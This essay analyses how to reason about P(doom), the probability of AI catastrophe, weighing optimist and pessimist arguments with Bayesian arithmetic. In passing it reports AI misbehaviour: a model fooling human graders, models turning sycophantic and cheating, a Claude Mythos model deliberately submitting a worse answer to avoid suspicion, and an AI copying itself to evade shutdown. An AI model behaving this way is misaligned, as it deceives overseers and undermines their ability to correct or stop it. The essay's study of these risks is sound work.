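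Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He accepted most of their comparisons, including better access to an AI's internals and better control over its training, and was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He worried mainly about much smarter systems working where nobody could easily monitor them. Without a concrete proposal for passing alignment on, he did not think a risk below 1% was justified. Belrose and Pope had supplied the premise that turns their comparisons into an absolute claim, but Marks wanted an argument for it.

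Byrnes objected to a different step, arguing that people might not use an easy technical solution for controlling AI even if one exists. Somebody may still build an AI that strongly pursues some goal. Their reason might be money, military victory, an impressive result, a belief that making AI subservient is wrong, or just curiosity about what happens. Byrnes leans towards expecting a takeover even with an easy solution, though he says reasonable people can disagree. For the total probability to be 1%, the chance that people fail to use the solution and lose control as a result must also be below 1%.

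He also argued that the essay applies only to AI trained much like the language models of 2023, and asked its authors to disavow it if future AI was meaningfully different. Belrose "flatly" denied that the essay was so limited. She said its arguments hold as long as developers can adjust an AI's internal connections directly, instead of relying on rewards and punishments from outside.

In one exchange, Byrnes and Belrose disagreed about how much it helps that developers can control what an AI sees, but neither gave a number. Byrnes wrote that this control may not amount to much if the AI can reach important new conclusions just by thinking. Belrose answered that he was not denying that AI and people differ, only that the difference mattered, and that to her it obviously mattered a lot. She added that developers can also interrupt an AI's reasoning or return it to an earlier state. They agree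 that these powers make AI easier to control than it would otherwise be, but that is consistent with a likelihood ratio of either 1.1 or 50.

### Optimism at even odds

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a 2026 post, begins by complaining that other optimists argue badly. According to the post, the fact that Claude is nice and fairly good at moral philosophy does not address the fear that long training on results will produce a misaligned AI. Its own reason for hope is that the first AI systems to transform the economy could be quite stupid in many ways. As the author understands them, people at MIRI doubted that AI could be that useful without being dangerous, and the author considers language models substantial evidence that it can.

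One commenter replied that this argument shows only that we would be better off if AI progress stopped now than if there had never been any. That is very different from expecting a good outcome if progress continues. The distinction is correct, but it does not quite fit the post, because the post's baseline is what people expected before language models and its claim is about systems that developers have yet to build.

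The post also does not claim that a good outcome is likely. The author appears to have written in a reply that a P(doom) of 50% "seems totally reasonable". Someone who moves from 70% to 50% has cut the odds of catastrophe by more than half, which is a large optimistic update, but still thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not.

The size of the update also depends on where the risk comes from. Another commenter pointed out that most of the risk comes from the superintelligent systems that may follow a few years after the first transformative ones. Suppose someone put the risk at 60%, with 10 percentage points from the first systems and 50 from their successors. If they learn that the first systems will be harmless, but learn nothing about the successors, their estimate falls only to about 56%.

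The argument made by the post's defenders depends on the first systems helping with the later ones, and the discussion turned to whether they would. The hope was that AI would do much of the alignment research and that companies and society would become more concerned about safety. The first commenter objected that most alignment research so far had advanced AI capabilities about as much as safety. If that continues, AI that doubles the speed of both kinds of work would leave safety researchers as far from finishing in time as before. The author seems to have settled for the modest conclusion that automated alignment research looks viable and important, rather than that "alignment will be solved by default".

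### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Suppose a person accepts that superintelligent AI built with present methods would be 98% likely to kill everyone, and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds it that way. Their estimate of the risk from this route is then about 59%. Readers who quote the book's confidence as a P(doom) leave out the probability that somebody builds it.

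*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical reply, reconstructs the main argument. Developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it cannot do much harm. The AI later becomes far more intelligent and gets options that training never included, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it. It could then behave in a huge number of ways, most of them incompatible with human survival. This last step is a counting argument and has the problems described earlier.

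The book also argues that the proposed safeguards are insufficient, which can mean either that a safeguard might fail or that it almost certainly will. Suppose there are five independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough, and each has an 80% chance of failing. Their chances multiply, as in the chains of steps described earlier, so the risk that all five fail is only 33%. For that risk to reach 98%, each safeguard would need a 99.6% chance of failing. So even if every safeguard has a serious flaw, survival could still be more likely than not.

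Yudkowsky and Soares offer a single reason for all of them to fail, which would close the gap if correct. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. Soares (2023) gives a second reason in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Scientists' first theories usually fail somewhere when conditions change, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies, and people normally learn from the failure and try again. But he argues that the first serious failure with superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

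Yudkowsky and Soares infer near-certainty from these reasons, which apply to whole classes of safeguards, rather than from a list of separate weaknesses. Like Belrose and Pope's case, theirs supports its final number only if a few general premises are almost certainly true. If there is a 10% chance that the premises are wrong, and the risk in that case is 20%, the earlier formula for arguments that may be flawed lowers the estimate from 98% to about 90%.

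The critical reply disputes the premise that only a superhuman genius could help. Developers might train an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year, where people can still check its work. They could then ask it to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. The first AI would not need to pass what the author calls the "god emperor test", which is whether it would preserve democracy if given unlimited power. The author thinks most people would fail that test too.

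A commenter answered that this assumes the problem is already solved. When researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, it learned to fool the human graders with an optical illusion, and an AI might similarly fool people with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work. The author replied that people do have to align an AI themselves at some point, but that this AI needn't be much smarter than they are. The author also asked why an AI trained to follow instructions on one-year tasks would stop following them on similar tasks, and conceded that it might learn to scheme, but said the outcome "could go either way".

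Telling a plausible story about how disaster could be avoided doesn't show that the story is probable, but even a modest chance of it working rules out near-certain disaster. Someone who gives the story a 20% chance of working can't also give disaster a 98% chance. The author claims little more than this, concluding that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%, so someone at 90% could agree with everything in the reply except its reassuring title.

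The commenter also warned against treating a question as open just because one hasn't worked out the answer. Someone might think they can only guess the last digit of 139! (the product of every whole number from 1 to 139), but it must be 0 because 10 is one of those numbers. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky has found similar reasoning about AI, though less clear and concise. "I can't tell" is indeed not an argument for 50%, but anybody can check the one-line proof about the factorial. Without such a proof for AI, the commenter has explained why a person might reasonably be very confident, but has given other people little reason to share that confidence.

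Optimists also disagree about what some of the evidence means. Yudkowsky and Soares use birth control as an example of humans escaping the aims of evolution, the process that shaped them. The critical reply argues that most people still want children, often their own genetic children, so evolution's aims have carried over fairly well and the aims of AI training might too. Pope, in a comment on Soares's post, rejects comparisons with evolution almost completely because AI training works so differently. Either answer weakens the pessimists' example, but optimists can't fully rely on both, because if evolution has no bearing on AI, people's desire for children is no reason to be optimistic about AI.

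### Evidence that doesn't settle the matter

Pessimists often respond to well-behaved AI models by saying that they expected them. Soares compares Belrose and Pope to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce well and sees no reason to think they would invent birth control. Nobody expects squirrels to invent it, so he considers their failure to do so "no substantial evidence" about what smarter squirrels would do. Samin likewise writes that he had predicted today's AI systems could oversee one another, and that he learns little from this about superhuman systems.

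Soares and Samin are making claims about a likelihood ratio, and they may be right that it is close to 1. It would be a mistake, though, to treat it as exactly 1, or to treat evidence as worthless because it leaves the question open. Anyone who would have become more pessimistic if early models had been uncontrollable has to become less pessimistic when they turn out to be controllable, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose someone at 80% thought there was a 20% chance that early models would be uncontrollable, and would have gone up to 95% if they were. When the models turn out to be controllable, this person has to come down to about 76%.

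Soares calls having access to an AI's internal connections a "reason for hope", but he thinks the slow pace of interpretability research undermines it. Pope replied that the advantage is being able to adjust the connections during training, whether or not anyone understands them. He also complained that Soares had answered a claim that AI will understand human values, when the essay claimed that AI will come to act on them before it becomes dangerous. But Pope and Soares would both expect a fairly weak model to behave decently, so such behaviour is little evidence for one view over the other.

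*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, shows that someone can worry about AI risk without downplaying reassuring evidence. Its author thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and would find it a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after ideal reflection. These views are consistent with the title, which refers to the problem that remains.

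Pessimists can also make too much of bad news. In spring 2025 the newsletter *AI 114 Liars Sycophants and Cheaters* discussed models that had become less trustworthy, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. It reported that all the dangers people had warned about were "showing up ahead of schedule", but that they were fairly harmless and remarkably easy to spot. Their early arrival gives some support to the pessimists' theory, while how easy they were to spot is mildly reassuring. The newsletter mentioned both, so it didn't treat the failures as proof of doom. It also predicted that the problem would "only" get worse as reinforcement learning increased. The much more serious incidents of 2026 fit that forecast, though better behaviour on some tests does not.

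When a list of warnings is long, some of them are likely to match what happens. A commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* praised MIRI for trying to think of everything that could go wrong, and noted that most surprises so far had been on its list, but many items on the list had not happened. For example, a list might have 20 possible failures, each with a 50% chance of appearing in early models if alignment is very hard and a 30% chance if it is manageable. If the failures are independent, each one that appears multiplies the odds that alignment is very hard rather than manageable by 5/3, and each one that doesn't appear multiplies those odds by 5/7.

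| What people observe | What it favours |
|---|---|
| At least one failure on the list | Neither, since this is over 99.9% likely either way |
| Exactly 5 of the 20 | Manageable, by 12 to 1 |
| Exactly 8 of the 20 | Neither, to within about 5% |
| Exactly 12 of the 20 | Very hard, by 31 to 1 |

The fact that another warning has come true is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with the number of warnings that haven't. The same applies when an optimist picks out a few that haven't come true. Real failures often share causes, which would make the larger ratios less extreme. Many warnings on such lists also concern AI that nobody has built yet, so the fact that they haven't come true isn't evidence either way.

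### Barnett and the grasp of human values

In one well-known dispute, critics answered a relative claim as if it were an absolute one. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated two problems. The first is to specify what people value, in a form developers can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The second is to make an AI care about that specification. Barnett argued that MIRI researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than they had thought. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said. So these researchers should probably move towards thinking alignment is easier than they had believed.

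The usual answer to Barnett was that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care. Soares made the same point against Belrose and Pope, writing that understanding "was never under dispute". Barnett had already agreed with this. He opens his essay by asking readers not to conclude that MIRI thought AI wouldn't understand human values, and he says that GPT-4 may not care about them. When a MIRI researcher raised the objection anyway, Barnett replied that he had never made the claim being criticized.

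He distinguished between an AI that understands human values privately and one that can report them on request. A superintelligence that understood people perfectly might lie or stay silent, so nobody could use its knowledge as a specification. GPT-4 answered openly and was far too weak to take over. Soares replied that he only partly saw why this should matter if everyone agreed that understanding ethics was never the hard part.

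How much GPT-4 should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose two people in 2016 each saw a 5% chance of making an AI care about human values, provided that somebody had specified those values well enough. One gave the specification a 20% chance and the other gave it 90%. If GPT-4 leads both to raise their estimate for the specification to 95%, the first person's overall chance of success goes from 1% to 4.75%, which multiplies the odds by almost five. The second person's goes from 4.5% to 4.75%, which barely changes the odds. Both still see about a 95% chance of catastrophe.

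This is why much of Barnett's essay is about old texts. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional portrayal of AI. But MIRI's technical agenda also stated that working out the intended goals was not enough, and that someone had to build the AI to pursue them. These passages support Barnett's view that MIRI expected both problems to be difficult. They don't show how much of the difficulty MIRI expected from each, and the size of the update depends on that.

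Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". On that view, AI would master language too late for developers to use that ability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would be this good at language so early, and called this an update to some of their models. He concedes part of Barnett's relative claim here, but not that alignment is easy.

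Some replies did address Barnett's claim. One was that GPT-4's judgements are only a proxy for human values, and that this proxy might fail badly if a far more powerful AI pursued whatever GPT-4 rated highly. Another was that MIRI used "human values" to mean what people would want if they knew and reflected much more, not what they say today. If either is right, GPT-4 solved less of the first problem than Barnett thought. He had anticipated the second objection, and argued that MIRI's early essays had described the task as capturing the judgements that ordinary people would make.

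Barnett claimed very little about the overall difficulty of alignment. He wrote that the complexity of human values doesn't tell us much about whether alignment is hard, and in the discussion he said that he was uncertain about the second problem and saw no strong evidence either way. He is more optimistic about AI than many people in the field, but he attributes this to a separate set of ideas in an April 2024 comment in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. That comment is a better starting point for arguing with his optimism than the 2023 essay, which does not rely on it.

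### Five questions for any such argument

This section applies the same five questions to an optimist's claim and a pessimist's. The first is Belrose's remark that even if developers could use only prompts (the text they give an AI), they would be better placed than with people. The second is the newsletter's forecast that misbehaviour will get worse.

| Question | "Better placed than with people" | "It's only going to get worse" |
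|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | Controlling a person | The models of spring 2025 |
| How large is the shift? | Not stated, though she gives a reason, which is that developers can run many controlled experiments | Not stated |
| What was the starting probability? | The risk from a person with a superhuman AI's abilities, which could be high | The reader's own estimate of catastrophe |
| Has the person already counted this factor? | Yes, if they already assumed that developers can test AI freely | Yes, if they already expected more capable AI to be less trustworthy |
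| What remains if the factor works as described? | Misuse, and developers who don't take the trouble to control their AI | The chance that people notice the failures and correct them in time |

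## Can today's evidence settle the absolute number?

Optimists and pessimists often agree about what AI models have done so far but disagree about what will follow. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that more evidence of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach about the same value from the available evidence. It classes the chance of an asteroid strike as canonical, but not P(doom).

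Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth by tracking its path, even though nobody has seen one destroy a civilisation. Suppose one astronomer starts with a 10% chance that a new asteroid will hit and another starts with 0.01%. They then get measurements that are a million times as probable if it will miss as if it will hit. The first astronomer's estimate falls to about 1 in 9 million and the second's to about 1 in 10 billion. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 1,100, but both chances are now too small to worry about.

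### Theories that fit the same record

The essay contrasts two frameworks, loosely modelled on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One treats advanced AI as an incoming asteroid, and the other as risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Each framework makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated, and simpler theories get higher starting probabilities. If both frameworks predict the record so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and that record can't change their relative odds.

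Averaging over many theories doesn't necessarily settle the absolute number. Suppose two people consider two groups of theories, one implying a 90% risk of catastrophe and the other a 5% risk. The first person favours the high-risk group by 32 to 1 and the second favours the low-risk group by 32 to 1, so their overall estimates are 87% and 8%. Evidence favouring the low-risk group by 1,024 to 1 would bring their estimates to 8% and 5%, but evidence favouring it by only 1.1 to 1 would leave them at 87% and 7%.

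That arithmetic is sound, but the essay assumes without proof that the ratio stays near 1. Its claim that a thousand years of safe AI would not help is true only of theories that predict no trouble in that time. Under a theory in which powerful AI has a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, humanity has a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years, so survival would be strong evidence against that theory, unless the objection about observation selection is right.

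The essay's second claim is that one event can move people's risk estimates in opposite directions. Its example is a new model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws unknown to its developers. Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. One thinks the exploits show that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over it, and doubles the odds. The other thinks they will frighten governments into regulating AI, and halves the odds. Their estimates are now 46% and 18%. Participants in the adversarial collaboration split in much the same way over very fast economic growth.

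If enough evidence widens the gap between people's estimates, agreement takes a long time. Suppose two people are 8 bits apart, and each finding moves them half a bit closer together or further apart. If 10% of findings widen the gap, they need about 20 findings on average to close it. They need 80 if the share is 40%, and 800 if it is 49%. Above 50%, the gap tends to grow. The essay doesn't estimate the real share, so it shows only that people could stay divided for a very long time.

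### Defining a permanent loss

The third problem is that people often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which means that after some date humanity never recovers. No finite stretch of history can confirm this, since a ruined civilisation might recover after another ten thousand years. The essay proves that any computer program that must classify futures after reading a finite part of each one will misclassify some.

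That proof doesn't show that the errors matter much. If a program misjudged futures with a total probability of one in a million, an estimate of 10% would hardly change. Ordinary vagueness about what counts as an existential catastrophe has a much larger effect. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by what actually happens or by what people could expect at the time. If a collapse left humanity a 10% chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the collapse could count as an existential catastrophe under the second kind of definition but not the first.

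Forecasters can avoid the problem of "never" by asking about an event by a set date, such as extinction by 2100. They then have to ask separately about outcomes this question leaves out, such as permanent rule by a dictator.

### Evidence has to discriminate

In the comments, one reader imagined aliens who have never known a meteor to hit their planet and now see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could use physics to predict what would happen. The reader argued that everyday knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics likewise bears on AI risk, and that an ideal reasoner could use it to overcome any starting probability. Such a reasoner could simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligence.

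The author agreed about the meteor because the aliens already understand how impacts work. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. More evidence won't help unless it distinguishes between theories, and even unlimited computing power cannot supply missing data.

The reader has shown that the lack of past catastrophes is not by itself a barrier to settling the absolute number. The author is right that even many facts are useless if every theory predicts them equally well, but hasn't shown that the facts about AI are like that. The author's answer to the simulation is also rather weak, because the simulation would rely on well-tested physics, not a disputed theory of AI. But no person can run the simulation, so it doesn't show how far people can get with the evidence they have.

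Rival views do make different predictions about the near future, and some of these now have answers.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2022, experts thought a gold-level result for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 more likely than superforecasters did | AI achieved it |
| In early 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a 5–10% chance that enough pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment | By November 2025, much larger models had shown little sign of it |
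| In November 2025, Hubinger expected models to become better at hiding misalignment | In 2026, researchers cited a Claude Mythos model that submitted a worse answer on purpose to avoid suspicion |

The second result led Hubinger to lower his estimate for that route to 1–5%, reducing the odds by a factor of about 2.6 between the midpoints of the two ranges. But it was the least likely of the three routes he had considered. He had given 10–15% to later training selecting a bad character, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks producing an AI that seeks power. He wrote that developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test this last route, the one that worried him most, so its likelihood ratio so far is probably close to 1, as the essay says.

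A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed that there has been little evidence about the hard parts. Current methods have produced intelligent systems that are not ruthless optimisers, and the commenter thinks it would take much more selection to make them so. Hubinger and the commenter are looking at the same record but expect different results from more training on long tasks. Hubinger wants researchers to study this early by deliberately creating misaligned models in the laboratory, which could provide evidence for one view over the other before the real danger arrives.

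Tests of AI progress affect only part of an estimate. The expert panel's medians for 2100 are 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Someone who accepts these medians and considers the two speeds equally likely has a total estimate of 6%. If the Olympiad result and others like it raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the total rises to 8.4%, but the 10% figure remains as uncertain as before.

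The Forecasting Research Institute will have another test in 2030, when it can check whether Bostrom says AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will say so at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to 1.

The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable warning sign, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates. They would also need to discuss how far. In the adversarial collaboration, a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have moved both groups' medians in the same direction, but by very different amounts.

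### Where a person expects their estimate to go

People can also test an estimate by asking how they expect it to change. In 2023, Carlsmith used the example of GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. This rule limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Let p be today's estimate and q the chance that it ever reaches x times p. If we freeze the estimate the first time it gets that high, the frozen estimate is at least xp with probability q and at least zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least q × xp, and since that expected value must equal p, q can be at most 1/x. A person at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to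 ever reaching 2%, and at most 10% to ever reaching 10%.

For people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, the same rule applies to the probability of a good outcome.

| Risk today | Possible later estimate | Greatest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1% |

The first row uses an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who later called it too generous. Carlsmith argues that many sceptics would not accept such limits if they thought about them. For example, someone whose estimate is below 0.1% might say they are waiting for a paper in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99% who would drop to 80% if researchers learned to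 read models' goals reliably can assign at most a 5% chance to that happening.

Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. He had originally put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if he saw such AI, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, so he thought 5% was too low.

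The rule allows people to predict the likely direction of a change in their estimate. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream they will learn whether the waterfall exists. There is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, which averages 8%. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks powerful AI is likely can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

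An estimate can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check only tests for consistency. Carlsmith also warns against keeping a bad number to stay consistent, and says it is better to admit the mistake. A future reaction should count only if it would be reasonable. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel doomed on the plane, but that feeling is no reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a crash now.

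The check also applies to anyone who accepts the February 2026 essay. If near-term evidence can't discriminate, they should expect their own P(doom) to barely change when the next model comes out.

### Alternatives to one number

A person who can't defend a single probability can give a range, but should explain what it covers. "5% to 50%" might describe the spread of expert opinion or the results of different assumptions. New evidence shifts both ends, so a finding that favours a good outcome by 4 to 1 turns that range into 1.3% to 20%, which is narrower in percentage points but just as wide in log odds. A range can still be informative. Transformer notes that even 5%, the bottom of David Dalrymple's range, could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

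In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends separating evidence for a catastrophe from evidence against it. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

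A 25% risk of catastrophe can thus mean two different things. One expert may be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another may be 0.1% certain that it will and 0.3% certain that it won't, with the remaining 99.6% assigned to ignorance. The second expert would presumably change their mind more easily. But combining such answers is difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if the rest is certainty of safety. Lohn admits that these methods can produce strange results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify something unknowable.

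Forecasters can also give estimates that depend on stated assumptions, such as the pace of progress or how governments respond. These estimates are useful because an overall probability already includes what people are expected to do about the danger. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of an impact would be almost zero, but that would be a poor reason to cancel the deflection programme.

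A third option is to give a probability distribution over how hard alignment is. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a well-known diagram of this with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous problem in the theory of computation) and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that disagreement about where alignment falls on this scale explains much of the spread in P(doom) estimates.

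It tries to place alignment relative to steam engines and the Apollo program by comparing amounts of work, using rough estimates from AI models. Safety work on steam engines took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had 3,600 to 27,000 so far. If the true figure is about 10,000, the author's guess that the work is 10–20% done implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is between the steam engine and Apollo. But the steam engine figure counts only safety work, while the rocketry figure counts all the engineering, so part of the gap between them comes from how the author counted.

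A distribution over alignment's difficulty still doesn't determine the risk. Hubinger is confident that developers would succeed if alignment were only as hard as building the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that we would probably still die, unless governments and developers took the danger more seriously. The invented numbers below show how much this disagreement affects the risk.

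| Difficulty | Probability | Risk, if developers handle solvable problems well | Risk, if they often don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Steam engine | 35% | 10% | 60% |
| Apollo | 35% | 40% | 80% |
| P versus NP | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Impossible | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| Total | 100% | 34% | 69% |

Two people who agree on the difficulty can therefore estimate the risk very differently. The table at least shows that they should be arguing about developers and governments.

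### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar cases or with a well-tested theory. Scientists estimating asteroid risk have both, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI risk have neither and are giving "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

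They also argue that track records can't show who exaggerates small risks. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1% is a worse forecaster than someone who knows the true probabilities. That figure assumes the two people answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If they answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand would probably be enough. But success on a thousand unrelated rare events would tell us little about a person's judgement of AI, so the broader objection still holds.

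Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should work well in that case too.

The usual reply to this kind of scepticism is that a choice implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that. This gives only an upper limit on the government's implied estimate, and the limit depends on the other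 figures. A government might also reject the rule on the political grounds that Narayanan and Kapoor give, and its choice would then imply nothing about how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a probability claim of their own when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The claim is relative, so it doesn't require an estimate of P(doom), but it does require evidence about how restrictions would change the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They therefore can't consistently dismiss all such evidence as too weak.

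*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities in policy, partly because they let people hold forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. So far, that record hasn't shown whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

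## Which decisions need an absolute probability?

Some decisions don't require an estimate of P(doom). Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety measures that cost the same. The first halves the odds of catastrophe and the second divides them by three. The second leaves a lower risk whether the starting risk is 1%, 50% or 99%, so people who disagree about that number can still agree on what to fund. Likewise, a developer choosing between two training methods that produce equally useful models can pick the safer one.

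If the two measures act on different routes to catastrophe, such as misaligned AI and misuse, the funder also needs to know which route carries more risk. The funder can make this comparison too without estimating the total risk.

A decision needs absolute probabilities when the options differ in something besides risk. If the safer training method makes a model 5% less useful, the developer has to weigh that loss against the fall in risk, and halving the risk from 2% to 1% is worth a thousand times as much as halving it from 0.002% to 0.001%. The same applies to decisions about how much to spend on safety and whether to build, release or pause. Deciding whether to pause requires an estimate of the absolute risk both with and without the pause. Someone who puts the risk at 90% either way would expect no safety benefit from pausing, while someone who thinks a pause would cut it from 3% to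 1% may have a strong reason to pause.

### What one bit is worth

Halving the odds of catastrophe is always a one-bit change, but the amount of risk it removes depends on the starting probability. A probability of p falls to p / (2 − p).

| Risk before | Risk after halving the odds | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
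| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

A safety measure that halves the odds of a catastrophe (from 1:1 to 1:2, for example) lowers its probability most, by about 17.2 percentage points, when the starting risk is 59%. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, each percentage point is worth $1 trillion. The measure is then worth up to $16.7 trillion to someone who puts the risk at 50%, $1 trillion to someone at 99% and $0.5 trillion to someone at 1%. The last two would pay fairly similar amounts for opposite reasons. The person at 99% expects a catastrophe even with the measure, while the person at 1% expects to avoid one even without it.

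Some people object to Yudkowsky's suggestion that researchers should value their work by the log odds it adds, because this can favour a plan with a lower overall chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its log odds average 8.3 bits below even odds, compared with 7.6 for the first plan, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the first. They would also prefer not to find out whether the second plan's chance was 0.1% or 1%, because finding out would lower their average by 0.8 bits, even though the knowledge itself harms nobody.

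Defenders of log odds can reply that they are a guide to what to do next, and that the final aim is still the highest probability of survival. If humanity's chance is 1%, it may take many successive improvements to raise it substantially. The first doubling of the odds adds only about 1 percentage point, but the sixth adds about 15 and brings the chance to 39%. The first doubling hardly seems worth the effort if judged by percentage points alone, but the later gains depend on it. Log odds also help people who don't know how high the risk is. A measure that doubles the odds of survival twice is better than one that takes the same resources and doubles them once, whether the risk is 50% or 99%.

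That defence works for ranking measures, but not for deciding how much to spend on them. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity's situation carries a 99% risk and a 20% chance that it carries a 50% risk. A measure that halved the odds in both situations would reduce the risk by 4.1 percentage points on average, and 3.3 of those points would come from the less likely situation. So when pessimists decide how much to spend on a measure, most of its value may come from the possibility that they are too pessimistic.

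### How much risk would faster growth justify?

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated the highest risk of extinction that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster economic growth. In their model, AI that can do all economically valuable work takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals are good for people, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%. In the simplest version, everyone dies at once if its goals are bad, and the model counts that as zero welfare. Write W₀ for total future welfare without such AI and W₁ for total future welfare if the AI turns out well. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

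p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

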